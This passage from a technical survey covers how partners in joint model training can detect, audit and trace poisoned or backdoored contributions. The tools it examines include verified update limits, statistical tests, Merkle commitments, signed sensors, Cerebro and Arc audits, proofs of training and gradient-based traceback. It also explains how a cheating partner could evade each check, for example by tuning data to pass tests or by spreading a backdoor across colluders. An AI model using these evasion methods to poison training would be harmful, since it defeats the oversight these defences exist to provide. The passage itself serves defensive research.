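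An update contains one such equation for every parameter. The verifier multiplies each by a random weight and adds them up, so E has to prove only one equation. If any of the original equations is false, the combined one is almost certain to be false too.

### Systems that check hidden updates

Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh introduced in 2017 for collecting statistics, uses secret sharing instead. A participant splits its input among two or more servers, along with a proof listing the result of every multiplication in the check. The servers encode these results as polynomials and test them at one random point, where a false proof almost always fails. The input stays secret as long as one server is honest. But *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) states that the proof is reliable only if all the servers are honest, so E must not run one of them.

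EIFFeL adapts this method to a single server by having the partners verify each other's proofs. It can enforce any test that examines one update at a time and consists of additions and multiplications with public numbers. For instance, it can check whether an update points in roughly the same direction as one computed from a trusted public dataset. EIFFeL is the most flexible of the systems, but it needs the most computing resources for long updates.

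RoFL and ACORN mainly check the size of either each number in the update or the update as a whole. RoFL makes a separate commitment for every parameter, whereas ACORN makes one for a list of parameters, which explains most of the difference in how much data they send. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) uses similar proofs but needs only three rounds of messages to compute a sum, however many partners take part.

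| System | What a partner proves | Who may cheat | Measured cost per partner and round | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | Any public arithmetic test of its update | Under a third of partners; the server may try to spy | 20.5 seconds in total and 132 MB for 10,000 numbers | Model with 273,000 parameters, compressed to 10,000 numbers |
| RoFL | Its update is within a size limit | Partners, but a cheat can force a restart | 154 seconds and 51 MB for 262,000 numbers | Model with 818,000 parameters |
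| ACORN | Its update is within a size limit | Partners; only one version removes cheats | 76 seconds and 0.8 MB for 262,000 numbers | Model with 818,000 parameters; lists of 1 million numbers |
| Armadillo | Its update is within a size limit | Up to 5% of partners in the tested setting | About 1.6 times the computation of ACORN's cheat-removing version | Lists of about 16,000 numbers |

*The tests used different computers and numbers of partners*

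RoFL can save time by checking a random sample of parameters, which the server picks after the partners have committed to their updates. If at least 0.5% of the parameters break the limit, about 3,700 checks reduce the chance of missing all of them to one in 100 million. For the model with 818,000 parameters, sampling cut the time per round from an estimated 5,386 seconds to 1,114, compared with 881 for secure aggregation alone. But sampling would probably miss an attacker who puts an enormous value in a single parameter, which is why Bell and colleagues reject it in a similar system.

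In the basic version of ACORN, a contribution that fails the check stops the round, so E could block training indefinitely. The stronger version makes both partners in a pair commit to their shared mask. A mismatch reveals that one of them has lied, and the server can exclude the cheat from the sum.

These designs are meant for hundreds or thousands of phones and are poorly suited to a coalition of five. EIFFeL's security theorem requires that fewer than $\lfloor (n-1)/3 \rfloor$ of the $n$ participants cheat. With five partners, that means fewer than one, so the theorem does not cover even E cheating alone. Covering one cheat would take seven partners. Armadillo's tests used a committee of 512 participants to help with decryption.

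The server's operator is another weak point. Ma and colleagues assume the operator follows the protocol, and they argue that RoFL and the basic version of ACORN have no formal proof of privacy against an operator who doesn't. A to D should therefore not let E or a close ally of E run the server.

A small coalition may do better with BREA, an earlier system that keeps updates hidden while applying Multi-Krum, the robust rule based on distances between updates. BREA's running time rises steeply with the number of partners. In Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' tests, which used updates of 1,000 numbers, each round took about 190 seconds with 250 partners but under three seconds with 50. BREA does reveal the distance between every pair of updates, but five partners have only ten such distances, and many hospitals might accept revealing them in return for a robust rule.

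### Which bad contributions a size limit stops

The size of an update usually means its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose the updates of partners A, B, C and D have lengths 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Following RoFL, the coalition sets the limit at 1.5 times the median of the lengths that all five partners report. Whatever E reports, the median stays between 1.0 and 1.1, so the limit is between 1.5 and 1.65.

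| What E contributes | Length of update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An update multiplied by 30 | 30 | Rejected |
| An update trained on 250 backdoor records among 200,000 | 1.0 | Accepted |
| An update trained on real border incidents chosen to blame the neighbour | 1.1 | Accepted |
| Zeros, because E did no training | 0 | Accepted |
| An honest update from a hospital with very unusual patients | 2.4 | Rejected unless E shrinks it |

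*The lengths are illustrative*

RoFL's experiments support the first two rows. With no limit on the length of updates, one participant planted a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 in one task and 100 in another. A limit prevented this, even when the attacker adapted to it.

The limit was much weaker against an attacker who took part in every round and targeted rare inputs. One attacker among 30 participants taught a model to read European-style sevens as ones, and the backdoor worked half the time after 75 rounds. When the attacker targeted ordinary sevens instead, the success rate stayed below 10%, because the other participants had plenty of ordinary sevens and kept correcting the model. Adding an artificial trigger to common images made them behave like rare ones, and the attack worked again. A size limit therefore works worst against a backdoor whose trigger A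 to D have never seen.

E, with a 20% share, also has more weight than the attackers in most of these tests. In the same digit task, the backdoor on ordinary sevens almost never worked when the attacker controlled up to 6.6% of participants, but it worked more than half the time at 26.7%.

A stricter limit would reduce E's influence further, but it would also slow training and shrink honest updates, which would hurt the hospital with unusual patients the most.

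### Statistical tests on hidden records

Testing the data itself can catch some faults that testing the update misses. The simplest test is a range check on each record, such as rejecting ages below 0 or above 120. E could pass this check by listing every patient's age as 45. *HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests the distribution of a whole hidden dataset before the partners train on it under MPC. It combines MPC with zero-knowledge proofs and is designed to withstand partners who break the protocol.

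Holmes was more than ten times faster on classical statistical tests than the three alternatives Chang and colleagues compared it with, and up to 10,000 times faster on tests that involve several variables at once. These tests don't involve a model, so the time they take depends on the dataset and the test, not on the size of the model the partners later train.

One classical test, the chi-squared test, would expose the heavily slanted border data in the earlier example. It compares the number of records observed in each category, $o_k$, with the number expected, $m_k$:

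$$\chi^2 = \sum_k \frac{(o_k - m_k)^2}{m_k}$$

E contributed 2,000 incidents, and its neighbour fired first in 1,800 of them. If the agreed reference is an even split, the expected counts are 1,000 each, and the chi-squared statistic is 640 + 640 = 1,280. A random sample would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so E fails the test by a wide margin.

But E knows the test in advance, so it could submit 1,043 incidents in which the neighbour fired first and 957 in which its own side did, and pass with a result of 3.70. It could also submit 1,000 of each but choose the neighbour's worst attacks and its own side's warning shots. A further test on casualties would catch that, if A to D thought of it. An honest hospital with unusual patients would fail many of these tests, just as it would if the records were visible.

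A zero-knowledge proof can show that data passes a written test, but not that the data is true. If E invents 200,000 patients with plausible ages, diagnoses and test results, the proof that their records pass the test will still be valid. No calculation on the records alone can show that the patients exist.

### What private training can handle

All the models in these tests are tiny compared with current language models. Ma and colleagues excluded large language models from Armadillo's scope because they considered training them by federated learning generally impractical. That view is too strict for partners with data centres, who can use LoRA to keep their updates small. But a LoRA update for a model of 7 billion parameters can still contain almost 17 million numbers, about 1,000 times as many as in Armadillo's largest test and 16 times as many as in ACORN's.

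ACORN's running time gives a rough idea of how long this would take. A partner needed 296 seconds to process about 1 million numbers on one thread of a laptop, and the time grows in proportion to the length of the list. At that rate, a LoRA update would take about 80 minutes per round, and a full update of 7 billion numbers about 23 days. Dividing the work evenly among 100 processor cores would cut those times to under a minute and about five and a half hours. Size checks on LoRA updates therefore look feasible for well-equipped partners, although the verifier would need much more memory than Bell and colleagues' laptop, which ran out when verifying proofs for lists of about 524,000 numbers.

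More complex proofs take far longer to produce. In RoFL's tests, a specialised method took 5.5 seconds to prove that 8,192 numbers were within a limit, while two versions built on Groth16, an efficient general-purpose proof system, took 208 and 610 seconds. A proof that E had computed its update correctly would have to cover every multiplication in its training, instead of a few simple conditions on each number in the result.

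Training a language model entirely under MPC is further out of reach. A typical model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers, each of which outputs 4,096 numbers per token. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would train on 140 billion tokens. If the servers exchanged one eight-byte number for each of these outputs, they would send about 147 petabytes, which would take almost four years over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Real protocols exchange many times more, because each layer involves several multiplications and comparisons. By the same calculation, fine-tuning on 50 million tokens would take at least 12 hours, so small fine-tuning jobs are more realistic than training from scratch.

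### Joint AI work between allies

States have shown interest in these methods mainly as a way to share data without giving up control of it. *On Collaborative Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Operations Between Allies* (Bogdanov, 2023), a report from the Estonian company Cybernetica, which develops secure-computing technology, makes this case. It argues that MPC, federated learning, encrypted computation and trusted hardware can reduce how much allies need to trust each other. Bogdanov also points to practical obstacles. Each ally would need compatible computers under its own control. At the time, the rules for sending personal data from the European Union to the United States were unsettled, and no big American cloud company offered a secure platform that worked across different clouds at scale.

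He proposes two pilot projects. In the first, European and American researchers would combine health statistics for large populations, starting with totals that cannot easily identify a patient. This is a sensible start because adding hidden totals takes little computation and partners can compare many of the results with published national figures.

The second project is a network for allies to send each other machine-readable alerts about cyberattacks. It might eventually support "semi-automated counter-operations", including offensive ones. The report's safeguards would stop allies from processing the data in ways its owners had not agreed to, but the report proposes no test of whether an alleged attack took place. A false alert from E could provoke action against an innocent country, and if the system combined the alerts under MPC, the other allies might not be able to tell who had sent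 the false one.

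## Proving where data came from and that it was used as agreed

If allies had to sign their cyberattack alerts before a system combined them, investigators could later find out which ally had sent a false one. The signature would not show whether the attack took place. Similar tools can show that a training record came from E, that nobody has changed it since, and that a particular model learned from it, but they cannot show whether the record is true.

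If a camera on E's border photographs an incident, the picture goes into E's archive, where someone labels it. E then contributes it with its other records, and a training program trains a model on the pooled data. E could alter or swap the picture at any of these steps, and no single safeguard covers them all.

### Hashes and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, called its hash. The common hash function SHA-256 always produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one pixel of a picture gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. If E publishes a picture's hash today, A to D can check next year whether E has changed the picture.

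A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, is left. In a toy example with four records, the rule for combining two hashes is to multiply the first by 7 and the second by 3, add the products and keep the last two digits.

| Record | Its hash | Hash of the pair | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 25 | 97 |
| 2 | 47 | | |
| 3 | 83 | 74 | |
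| 4 | 31 | | |

E publishes only the root, 97. To prove that record 3 belongs to the set, E shows B the record and two hashes, 31 and 25. B hashes the record and gets 83, combines that with 31 to get 74, and combines 25 with 74 to get 97. If E had altered the record so that its hash became 84, B would get 81 and then 18 instead of 97. Under the toy rule, E could easily invent other hashes that lead back to 97, but with a real hash function this is practically impossible.

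Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to each proof. For E's 200,000 records, a proof takes 18 hashes, or 576 bytes.

Merkle trees solve one problem with random inspections, which is that E can show the inspector a clean dataset and then contribute a different one. E should publish its root first. The inspector then picks 1,000 record numbers at random, and E reveals those records with their proofs. E cannot replace a bad record by then because the replacement would not match the root. Whoever trains the model must later check that E's data has the same root.

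A plain hash does not always keep a record secret. If a record contains only an age, a sex and one of a few hundred diagnoses, a curious partner can hash every combination until one matches. E therefore adds a long random number to each record before hashing it, and reveals the number only when it reveals the record. The root then works as a commitment to the whole dataset.

### Signatures

E needs a digital signature to show that it vouched for the data, because a hash doesn't show who did. E signs the root with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. E can't later deny having supplied the dataset unless it claims that someone stole its private key.

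Gustavus Simmons's *The Practice of Authentication* (1986) defines authentication as checking that a message came from its supposed sender, that nobody has altered it, and that it does not repeat an earlier genuine message. The last check is easy to overlook, but unless the signature also covers a date or serial number, E could pass off last year's genuine footage as this year's.

Simmons, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also describes an older method that the US military used. The sender and receiver each hold a sealed packet containing the same random code. The sender opens its packet, adds the code to the end of the message and encrypts both together. The receiver decrypts the result and accepts the message only if it ends in that code. If the code is $r$ bits long, an outsider's forgery succeeds with probability $2^{-r}$, or about one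 in a million for 20 bits.

A secret code shared by sender and receiver protects them against outsiders but not against each other. The receiver could have written the message itself, so B could not prove to C that a message came from E. Digital signatures solve this problem because B has only E's public key, which can check signatures but not make them.

### Signing at the sensor

If E signs its pictures at headquarters, it can alter them first. Arms-control engineers faced the same problem with nuclear test bans, because verifying a ban requires seismic sensors on the territory of states that might cheat. The monitoring state wants to be sure that the host has not changed the data, while the host wants to read everything the sensor sends, in case the sensor is also being used to spy. Encrypting the data would satisfy the monitoring state but not the host, which could no longer read it.

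The monitor seals a signing unit inside the sensor and gives the host the public key, so the host can read every message but cannot forge one. These signatures protect the monitor but not the host, because the monitor may have kept a copy of the private key and could use it to fake evidence of a test and blame the host.

*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) describes a solution that chains two or more authentication channels, so that each party needs to trust only the part it supplied. No data has to be kept secret from anyone, and nobody can forge a message undetected unless all the parties collude. An outside arbiter can also be convinced that the data is authentic. Sandia took almost two decades to develop the full solution.

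The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses related methods. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, also from Sandia, recommends public-key authentication at all critical stations because many countries have to rely on the same data. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* reports that a station must authenticate its data to be certified. Engineers had already shown that authentication worked at stations that record ground vibrations and low-frequency sound. The paper covers stations that sample the air for radioactive particles and report by email, for which engineers had proposed an open standard for signed messages.

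Each of the five coalition partners could seal its own signing unit into the camera on E's border, and the coalition would accept only pictures with all five signatures. E could still see every picture. Partners A to D could not fake a picture to incriminate E, because they would lack E's signature.

If the units also number the pictures, the other partners can tell when some are missing. In the earlier example, D and E watched the same stretch of border, and E handed over only 300 of the 500 incidents that D had logged. With numbered records, A to D would see that 200 numbers were missing from the sequence, even if D had no camera there. They would not know what the missing pictures showed, but they could ask E about them.

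Simmons's scheme covers only tampering with the data and depends on the sensor itself working. E could still stage an incident in front of the camera or turn it away at the right moment. Faking an earthquake record is harder, because a large explosion shakes sensors in many countries at once. E may also refuse to install its partners' sealed units, and would have some reason to, because a signature can carry a hidden message.

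Much training data doesn't come from a sensor that can sign it. A diagnosis, for example, is a doctor's judgement, and most hospital archives date from before anyone thought of signing them. For these records, a signature shows only what the hospital held on the day it signed.

### Provenance records and the 2025 guidance

A provenance record lists where data came from and how it was later changed, for example by cropping, translating, labelling or merging. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, explains how to keep one. Its central recommendation is a signed, append-only database, where people can add entries but can't change existing ones unnoticed.

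The supplier signs the original data, and whoever changes it signs the new version. A cropped picture, for example, becomes a new entry beside the original, with a note of the change. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate and stops the run if the check fails. The guidance also recommends signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge, which is sensible because partners may need the records to settle a dispute ten years later.

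Provenance standards differ in what they describe. Content credentials, cryptographically attached to a media file, can record its creator, the tools used and any edits. A data statement describes a whole dataset, so that users can judge what biases a model may learn from it and where its results are likely to hold. The NSA says such metadata should include details such as structure, purpose and collection method. It also quotes a warning that readers cannot tell from content credentials alone whether content is "true".

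The provenance record should also include each contributor's signed statement of whether it collected the data itself and which model generated any synthetic records. E could lie about both, but a false signed statement would help A to D prove a breach of contract.

The guidance also suggests that data buyers require suppliers to formally certify that a dataset contains no known compromised data. This puts pressure on careless suppliers but does little about a backdoor that nobody has discovered, because a supplier could still sign the certificate in good faith.

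Hashes are especially useful for datasets that consist of web links. When a website's registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and replace the pictures the dataset links to. By the NSA's figures, an attacker can often buy enough domains to poison such a dataset for about $1,000, and in some cases for $60. To guard against this, the dataset's curator can publish a hash of each item, and users can discard any download that does not match.

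A record can be wrong even if its hash matches. Gu and colleagues examined the 1,000 entries for one actor in VGG-Face, a collection of links to photographs of faces. Only 49.7% led to a correct picture of him, 26.0% of the links no longer worked, and 24.3% led to pictures that were clearly mislabelled. If the curators had published hashes of the original pictures, the mislabelled ones would still have matched.

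The NSA's recommendation to add enough clean data to outnumber poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them, now looks weak. Souly and colleagues later found that using a hundred times as much clean fine-tuning data hardly weakened their backdoor.

An append-only database can also conflict with privacy law, which may require a hospital to delete a patient's record. With a Merkle tree, the hospital can delete the record and its random number but keep the hash, so the root remains valid for the other records. However, nobody can examine the deleted record if it later comes under suspicion.

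### Reopening the data after training

A backdoor may stay hidden for months after training ends. *Cerebro* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform on which organisations train a model under MPC and can later audit the data each of them used.

Before training, each partner commits to its data, signs the commitment together with a number unique to that job, and sends both to all the others. The training program first checks that each partner's input matches its commitment. If one does not, the program stops and no partner gets a model, but it does not show who cheated.

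If the finished model misbehaves, the partners can demand an audit. Zheng and colleagues give the example of self-driving car companies whose shared model mistakes a marked stop sign for a speed limit sign. The companies would agree on a test, such as a search for training pictures that resemble the marked sign. A third-party auditor would then check that each company had sent everyone the same commitment. The auditor would run the test with each company separately under MPC, without seeing the pictures.

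When several parties run an MPC protocol and it fails, they often cannot tell who caused the failure. If the auditor runs the protocol with one company at a time, it knows that company caused any failure. This works only if the auditor follows the protocol and colludes with nobody. Cerebro treats any partner that stays offline or breaks off the audit as malicious.

In a test with 27,000 records of 23 values each, committing and signing took 24.4 seconds. Checking the commitment under MPC took about 4.5 days one value at a time, but 2.23 hours in a batch. Liao and colleagues point out that the batch method depends on the order of the records. If E has since sorted its archive by date, the check will fail and E will look guilty of tampering. Partners should therefore store the original order with the data.

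Liao and colleagues regard lost data as one of Cerebro's main weaknesses. Nobody can reconstruct data from a commitment to it, so if E says its disks have failed, nobody can recover the records or prove that E is lying. Under Cerebro's rule, E would still be found guilty. This is harsh on a hospital that really has lost its archive, but a more lenient rule would encourage cheats to claim that they had lost their data.

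A coalition could avoid this dilemma by collecting backups before training. Each partner would give the auditor an encrypted copy of its data and split the decryption key among all five partners, so that any three could reconstruct the key. The auditor would have to check that the copy matched the commitment, because E could otherwise deposit 200,000 blank pages. E would have to accept that three partners working with a corrupt auditor could read its records.

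### Arc's receipts

Cerebro audits each partner's dataset separately, but an investigation often has to start from a single bad prediction. If the shared model gives one of A's patients a wrong diagnosis, A needs to show which model produced it and which data that model was trained on. Arc, a system by Lycklama and colleagues, links the prediction, the model and the training data with a short cryptographic receipt.

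During training, each partner commits to its data, and the computers that run the training check the data against these commitments. The computers then commit to the finished model and to the random numbers that training used, and sign the full list of commitments. Each partner checks that its own commitment is on the list and adds its signature. The list includes the random numbers because they decide the order in which the model sees the records, and an attacker who controls that order can influence what the model learns even from clean data.

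When A later asks the model for a diagnosis, Arc extends the receipt with commitments to the scan and the answer, and the model's owner signs it. A checks the signatures before accepting the result.

In an audit, A presents the receipt, and the other parties must supply the same model and data again. Arc checks the signatures and compares everything with the commitments. If something does not match, it identifies the party responsible. It runs the audit under MPC only after these checks. The audit might test whether tiny changes to the scan would have changed the diagnosis, or estimate whose data influenced the diagnosis most.

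Arc's guarantees hold only if at least one party that supplies inputs or receives results is honest, and at least one computer is honest in each phase that uses MPC. Lycklama and colleagues tested Arc with three computers and the faster honest-majority protocols, so E and one ally could have defeated that setup by running two of the computers.

Much of Arc's speed comes from the way it compares data with a commitment. The obvious method is to hash the data again under MPC, which is slow because hash functions involve many steps that require the computers to exchange messages. Arc instead treats the data as the coefficients of a polynomial and checks its value at one random point:

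$$\rho = \omega + \sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i\,\beta^i$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_d$ are the numbers in the dataset, and $\omega$ is a random number that hides the result. The parties choose the point $\beta$ together after E has committed to the dataset and $\omega$. Suppose E committed to the numbers 3, 1 and 4 and to $\omega = 10$, and the parties draw $\beta = 2$. The result is 10 + 6 + 4 + 32 = 52. If E supplies 3, 2 and 4 for the audit instead, the result is 56, and E cannot prove that this agrees with its commitment.

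Two different lists of $d$ numbers give the same result for at most $d$ values of $\beta$. Arc draws $\beta$ from such a large range that E has practically no chance of hitting one of those values. The calculation takes little work under MPC because the computers only add hidden numbers and multiply them by public ones, which each can do without contacting the others.

| Model | One pass of training under MPC | Added by Arc | Added by hashing under MPC | Added by a method based on Cerebro's |
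|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income prediction, 3,000 parameters | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds | 570 seconds |
| Digit recognition, 431,000 parameters | 123 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours | 22 hours |
| Photo classification, 3.9 million parameters | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| Language model, 85 million parameters | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

*Times on a fast local network, with computers that follow the protocol. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated some of the larger figures.*

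Lycklama and colleagues describe Arc as up to 10,000 times faster and up to a million times more concise than the alternatives. The storage savings are relative to the method based on Cerebro's, which requires 11 gigabytes for the language model, while a client using Arc stores 720 bytes per prediction. The hashing method needs only 608 bytes, so Arc's only advantage over it is speed.

The table also shows that record-keeping is no longer the main obstacle. Arc added 11 minutes to a 5.4-day training run, and that run only fine-tuned a small language model on 2,500 examples. A coalition that can train a model under MPC can also run Arc, but few could train a large model under MPC.

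### Proofs of training

In federated learning, E trains on its own machines. A Merkle root shows which data E held on a certain date, but not that E computed its update from that data, so E could commit to a clean dataset and train on a poisoned one.

In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, a way for a trainer to convince a verifier that a model came from the data the trainer declared. The trainer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and hands them over with the data, its order and the training code. The verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training for each from its starting checkpoint and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

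The verifier can also check for the brief improvement a model shows on records it has just seen. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the records E says it just used, E probably skipped them. This check would help expose a free-rider that claims to have trained on 200,000 records but used far fewer.

Suppose E's training has 100 intervals and the verifier repeats ten of them at random. If E slipped undeclared data into one interval, it has a 90% chance of escaping detection. If it spread the data over 20 intervals, the chance falls to about 10%. The verifier should always repeat the last interval, because no later training could weaken a backdoor planted there.

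Repeating the training on different hardware gives slightly different numbers, so the verifier has to tolerate small deviations and could miss a weak manipulation. The verifier must also see the data, which for E's records requires a neutral auditor with enough computing power on E's premises. An earlier method, proof-of-learning, has similar drawbacks. Lycklama and colleagues rejected it for Arc because checking it requires the original data and a lot of retraining, which would be very slow under MPC.

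With a zero-knowledge proof of training, E doesn't have to show its data to anyone. E commits to its dataset and to the finished model, then proves that running the agreed training program on that dataset produces that model. The proof covers every step, so E can't hide undeclared data in an interval that nobody checks.

The drawback is the time E needs to produce the proof. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters, with 16 images per step. At that rate, proving one pass over E's 200,000 records would take about 130 days, although A to D could check the result in a fraction of a second. Occasional retraining by an auditor is therefore more realistic for most coalitions.

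None of these proofs helps if E openly commits to bad data. A dataset with 250 backdoor records among 200,000 still has a valid root, and a model trained on it still has a valid proof of training.

### Trusted hardware

Showing which program ran takes less computation with a trusted execution environment (TEE). When the processor loads a program into its protected area, it computes a hash of the code and signs it with a key built into the chip, producing a signed report called an attestation. The partners compare the hash with that of the code they have inspected, and release their data only if the two match.

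In CalTrain, the system that Gu and colleagues built for training on encrypted records, each partner checks the attestation and then sends its decryption key directly to the protected area. The program inside rejects data that was altered in transit or comes from an unregistered source. This stops outsiders from adding records, but a registered partner can still send poisoned ones.

After training, a program in a second protected area works out each record's label, contributor, and hash, along with a fingerprint of how the finished model represents the record. These items go into a database that the model's users can search. The fingerprint helps investigators find records that may have caused a fault, and the hash lets them confirm that the contributor has handed over the same record that was used in training.

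Intel's protected areas had only 128 megabytes of memory at the time and could not use graphics processors. Gu and colleagues therefore ran only the model's first layers, where the original images are easiest to recognise, inside a protected area and the rest outside. Two test models trained this way on 50,000 small photographs were as accurate as the same models trained without protection. Protecting two of the larger model's ten convolutional layers added 6% to its training time, and protecting all ten added 22%. Protecting the first three, which was enough to hide the images, added 8.1%.

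In this design, an attestation covers only the code in the protected area, so whoever runs the server could tamper with the layers outside it. The labels travel unencrypted, which in a coalition of hospitals would expose the diagnoses. Licensing restrictions kept the team from including attestation in the prototype, so the tests assumed that it had taken place. Some newer Nvidia graphics processors have similar protection built in, which removes the need to split the model this way.

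Gu and colleagues assumed that nobody would physically attack the processor. Researchers published physical attacks on such hardware in 2025, so a partner who owns the machine may be able to read its protected data or forge its attestations. Federated learning with a TEE at each site has this problem, because E would own the machine whose attestations the other partners rely on to check E. A to D would be safer with a server in a data centre that none of the five partners controls.

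### What each tool leaves unproved

Partners can combine these tools to trace a picture from the camera to the model's answer. But none of the tools checks whether a record is true when E first signs or commits to it, so a record of an invented patient or a staged border incident would pass every check.

| Tool | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Hash or Merkle root | The data has not changed since E published the root | Whether the data was true at that point, and who made it |
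| Digital signature | Someone with E's private key approved this exact data | Whether E told the truth, and whether someone stole the key |
| Signing sensor | This device recorded the data, and nobody has altered it since | Whether the scene was genuine and the sensor pointed the right way |
| Signed provenance record | What E declared about the data's origin and later changes | Whether E's declarations are true |
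| Cerebro's audit | E is showing the same data that it used in training | Whether the data is true, and what it contained if E has lost it |
| Arc's receipt | Which model gave an answer, and which data that model learned from | Whether the data is true or the answer correct |
| Proof-of-training-data | The intervals that the verifier repeated used the declared data | Whether the declared data is true, and what happened in the other intervals |
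| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The agreed program produced the model from the committed data | Whether the committed data is true |
| TEE attestation | The agreed code ran in the protected area, if nobody has broken the hardware | Whether the data that the code received is true |

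## Tracing a fault to a contributor and removing its influence

Suppose the five hospitals' shared model classifies a scan of one of hospital A's patients as clear, but a surgeon later finds a tumour. The scan has a small white square in one corner. Hospital A can use receipts and commitments to establish which model produced the result and which datasets it was trained on, but those datasets contain a million records, each of which changed the model's parameters a little. A still has to find out whether particular records caused the mistake and, if so, who supplied them.

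Traceback methods start from a model's wrong answer and look for the training records that caused it. Some remove a group of records and check whether the fault disappears. Others measure how much each record pushed the model towards the wrong answer during training.

### Removing records to see whether the fault disappears

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, built an early system of the first kind. Testing records one at a time would not work because a single poisoned record has little effect, and there are far too many possible groups of records to test each one. The researchers also tried influence functions, an established method for estimating how much each record affects an answer. On a set of 50,000 small photographs, precision (the share of flagged records that really were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned records found) were both below 69%. On ImageNet,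 which has 1.3 million images, the computation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

Their own method repeatedly splits the training data into two clusters of records that affect the model in similar ways. It then makes the model approximately unlearn one cluster, through a short round of further training. This teaches the model to give every possible label the same probability on that cluster while keeping its answers on the rest. The cluster counts as innocent if

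$$\ell\bigl(F^{-}(x_a),\,y_a\bigr) \le \ell\bigl(F(x_a),\,y_a\bigr)$$

Here $x_a$ is the misread scan, $y_a$ is the wrong answer, $F$ is the original model and $F^{-}$ is the model after unlearning the cluster. The loss $\ell$ is low when the model is confident in the wrong answer. If that confidence rises from 90% to 92%, the loss falls from 0.105 to 0.083, and the system rules the cluster out. If it drops to 30%, the loss rises to 1.20, and the cluster remains a possible cause. The system sets aside the clusters it has ruled out and keeps splitting the rest until it can rule out nothing more.

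In nine tests on images and malicious software, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. In the test with 50,000 photographs, 5,000 of them carrying a backdoor, the system would find about 4,945 of the 5,000 and wrongly flag about 25 clean photographs. That test took 11 minutes, and the slowest took three and a half hours. The poisoned records the system missed contributed little to the attack. In a test where the trigger was a pair of glasses, deleting the missed photographs before training lowered the attack's success by 0.08% on average, compared with 1.02% for the same number of poisoned photographs chosen at random.

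The investigator needs the model and all the training data, which suits a central pool but not partners who keep their records secret. *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* argues that private joint training needs its own audits because no known method makes it fully robust. Camel, a traceback system for models trained under MPC, tests each partner's entire dataset instead of clusters. According to Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) in *UTrace*, Camel approximately unlearns each dataset in turn and checks whether the error goes away. This works well if only one partner caused the error.

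### When two partners carry the same fault

Suppose D and E have each contributed 300 records with the same backdoor, and either set is enough to plant it in the model. If the coalition retrains once without D's records and once without E's, the backdoor survives both times, so each partner looks innocent.

Rose and colleagues prove that this can happen even with perfect retraining. Let $L_c$ be the model's loss on clean data and $L_p$ its loss on poisoned data, and let $\Theta_c$ and $\Theta_p$ be the sets of parameters that make each as low as possible. If at least one model belongs to both sets, then

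$$\arg\min_{\theta}\,\bigl[\alpha L_c(\theta) + (1-\alpha)L_p(\theta)\bigr] = \Theta_c \cap \Theta_p \quad\text{for every } 0<\alpha<1$$

The left side is the set of best models for data of which a share $\alpha$ is clean. The right side does not depend on $\alpha$, so the best models are the same whether 1% or 10% of the data is poisoned. Removing one of two poisoned datasets changes only $\alpha$, so it leaves the best models unchanged. A backdoor usually meets the condition, because clean records do not contain the trigger and a large enough model can learn both tasks without conflict. The theorem assumes ideal training, but it fits the evidence that adding clean data does little to dilute a backdoor.

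The coalition could remove partners two at a time, which adds ten tests for five partners and 190 for twenty. Three colluding partners would still evade these tests.

Approximate unlearning handles shared faults better than exact retraining does, because lowering a model's confidence on E's marked scans also lowers it on D's. But Rose and colleagues found two ways to exploit the approximation. In the first, the poisoned records had such inconsistent labels that the model already had low confidence on marked images, so unlearning the records changed little. The test then identified a single guilty owner among ten only 22% of the time, and never identified any when four were guilty. In the second, the backdoor made the model label each type of image as another type, so it worked only as long as the model could recognise images. Unlearning an honest owner's data weakened both that ability and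 the backdoor, which made the honest owner look guilty.

### Comparing the fault's gradient with each record's

UTrace, the system that Rose and colleagues propose instead, removes nothing. If the training step for a record also makes the wrong answer more likely, the record's gradient and the fault's gradient point in similar directions. UTrace saves copies of the model during training and scores each record $z$ against the fault $\hat z$, which is the misread scan labelled with the wrong answer:

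$$I(z,\hat z)=\sum_{t\in T}\eta_t\,\frac{g_t(z)\cdot g_t(\hat z)}{\lVert g_t(z)\rVert\,\lVert g_t(\hat z)\rVert}$$

$T$ is the set of saved copies, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate when the system saved copy $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on that copy. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for gradients at right angles. If the fault's gradient is (3, 4), a record with gradient (6, 8) has a similarity of 1, and a record with gradient (4, −3) has a similarity of 0. Dividing by the lengths keeps a record from scoring high only because its gradient is large.

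Averaging these scores over a partner's whole dataset would hide a small attack. Suppose E's 250 bad records score 0.9 each and all other records in the pool score 0.05. E's average over 200,000 records is then 0.051, practically the same as everyone else's. UTrace therefore averages only the $k$ highest scores:

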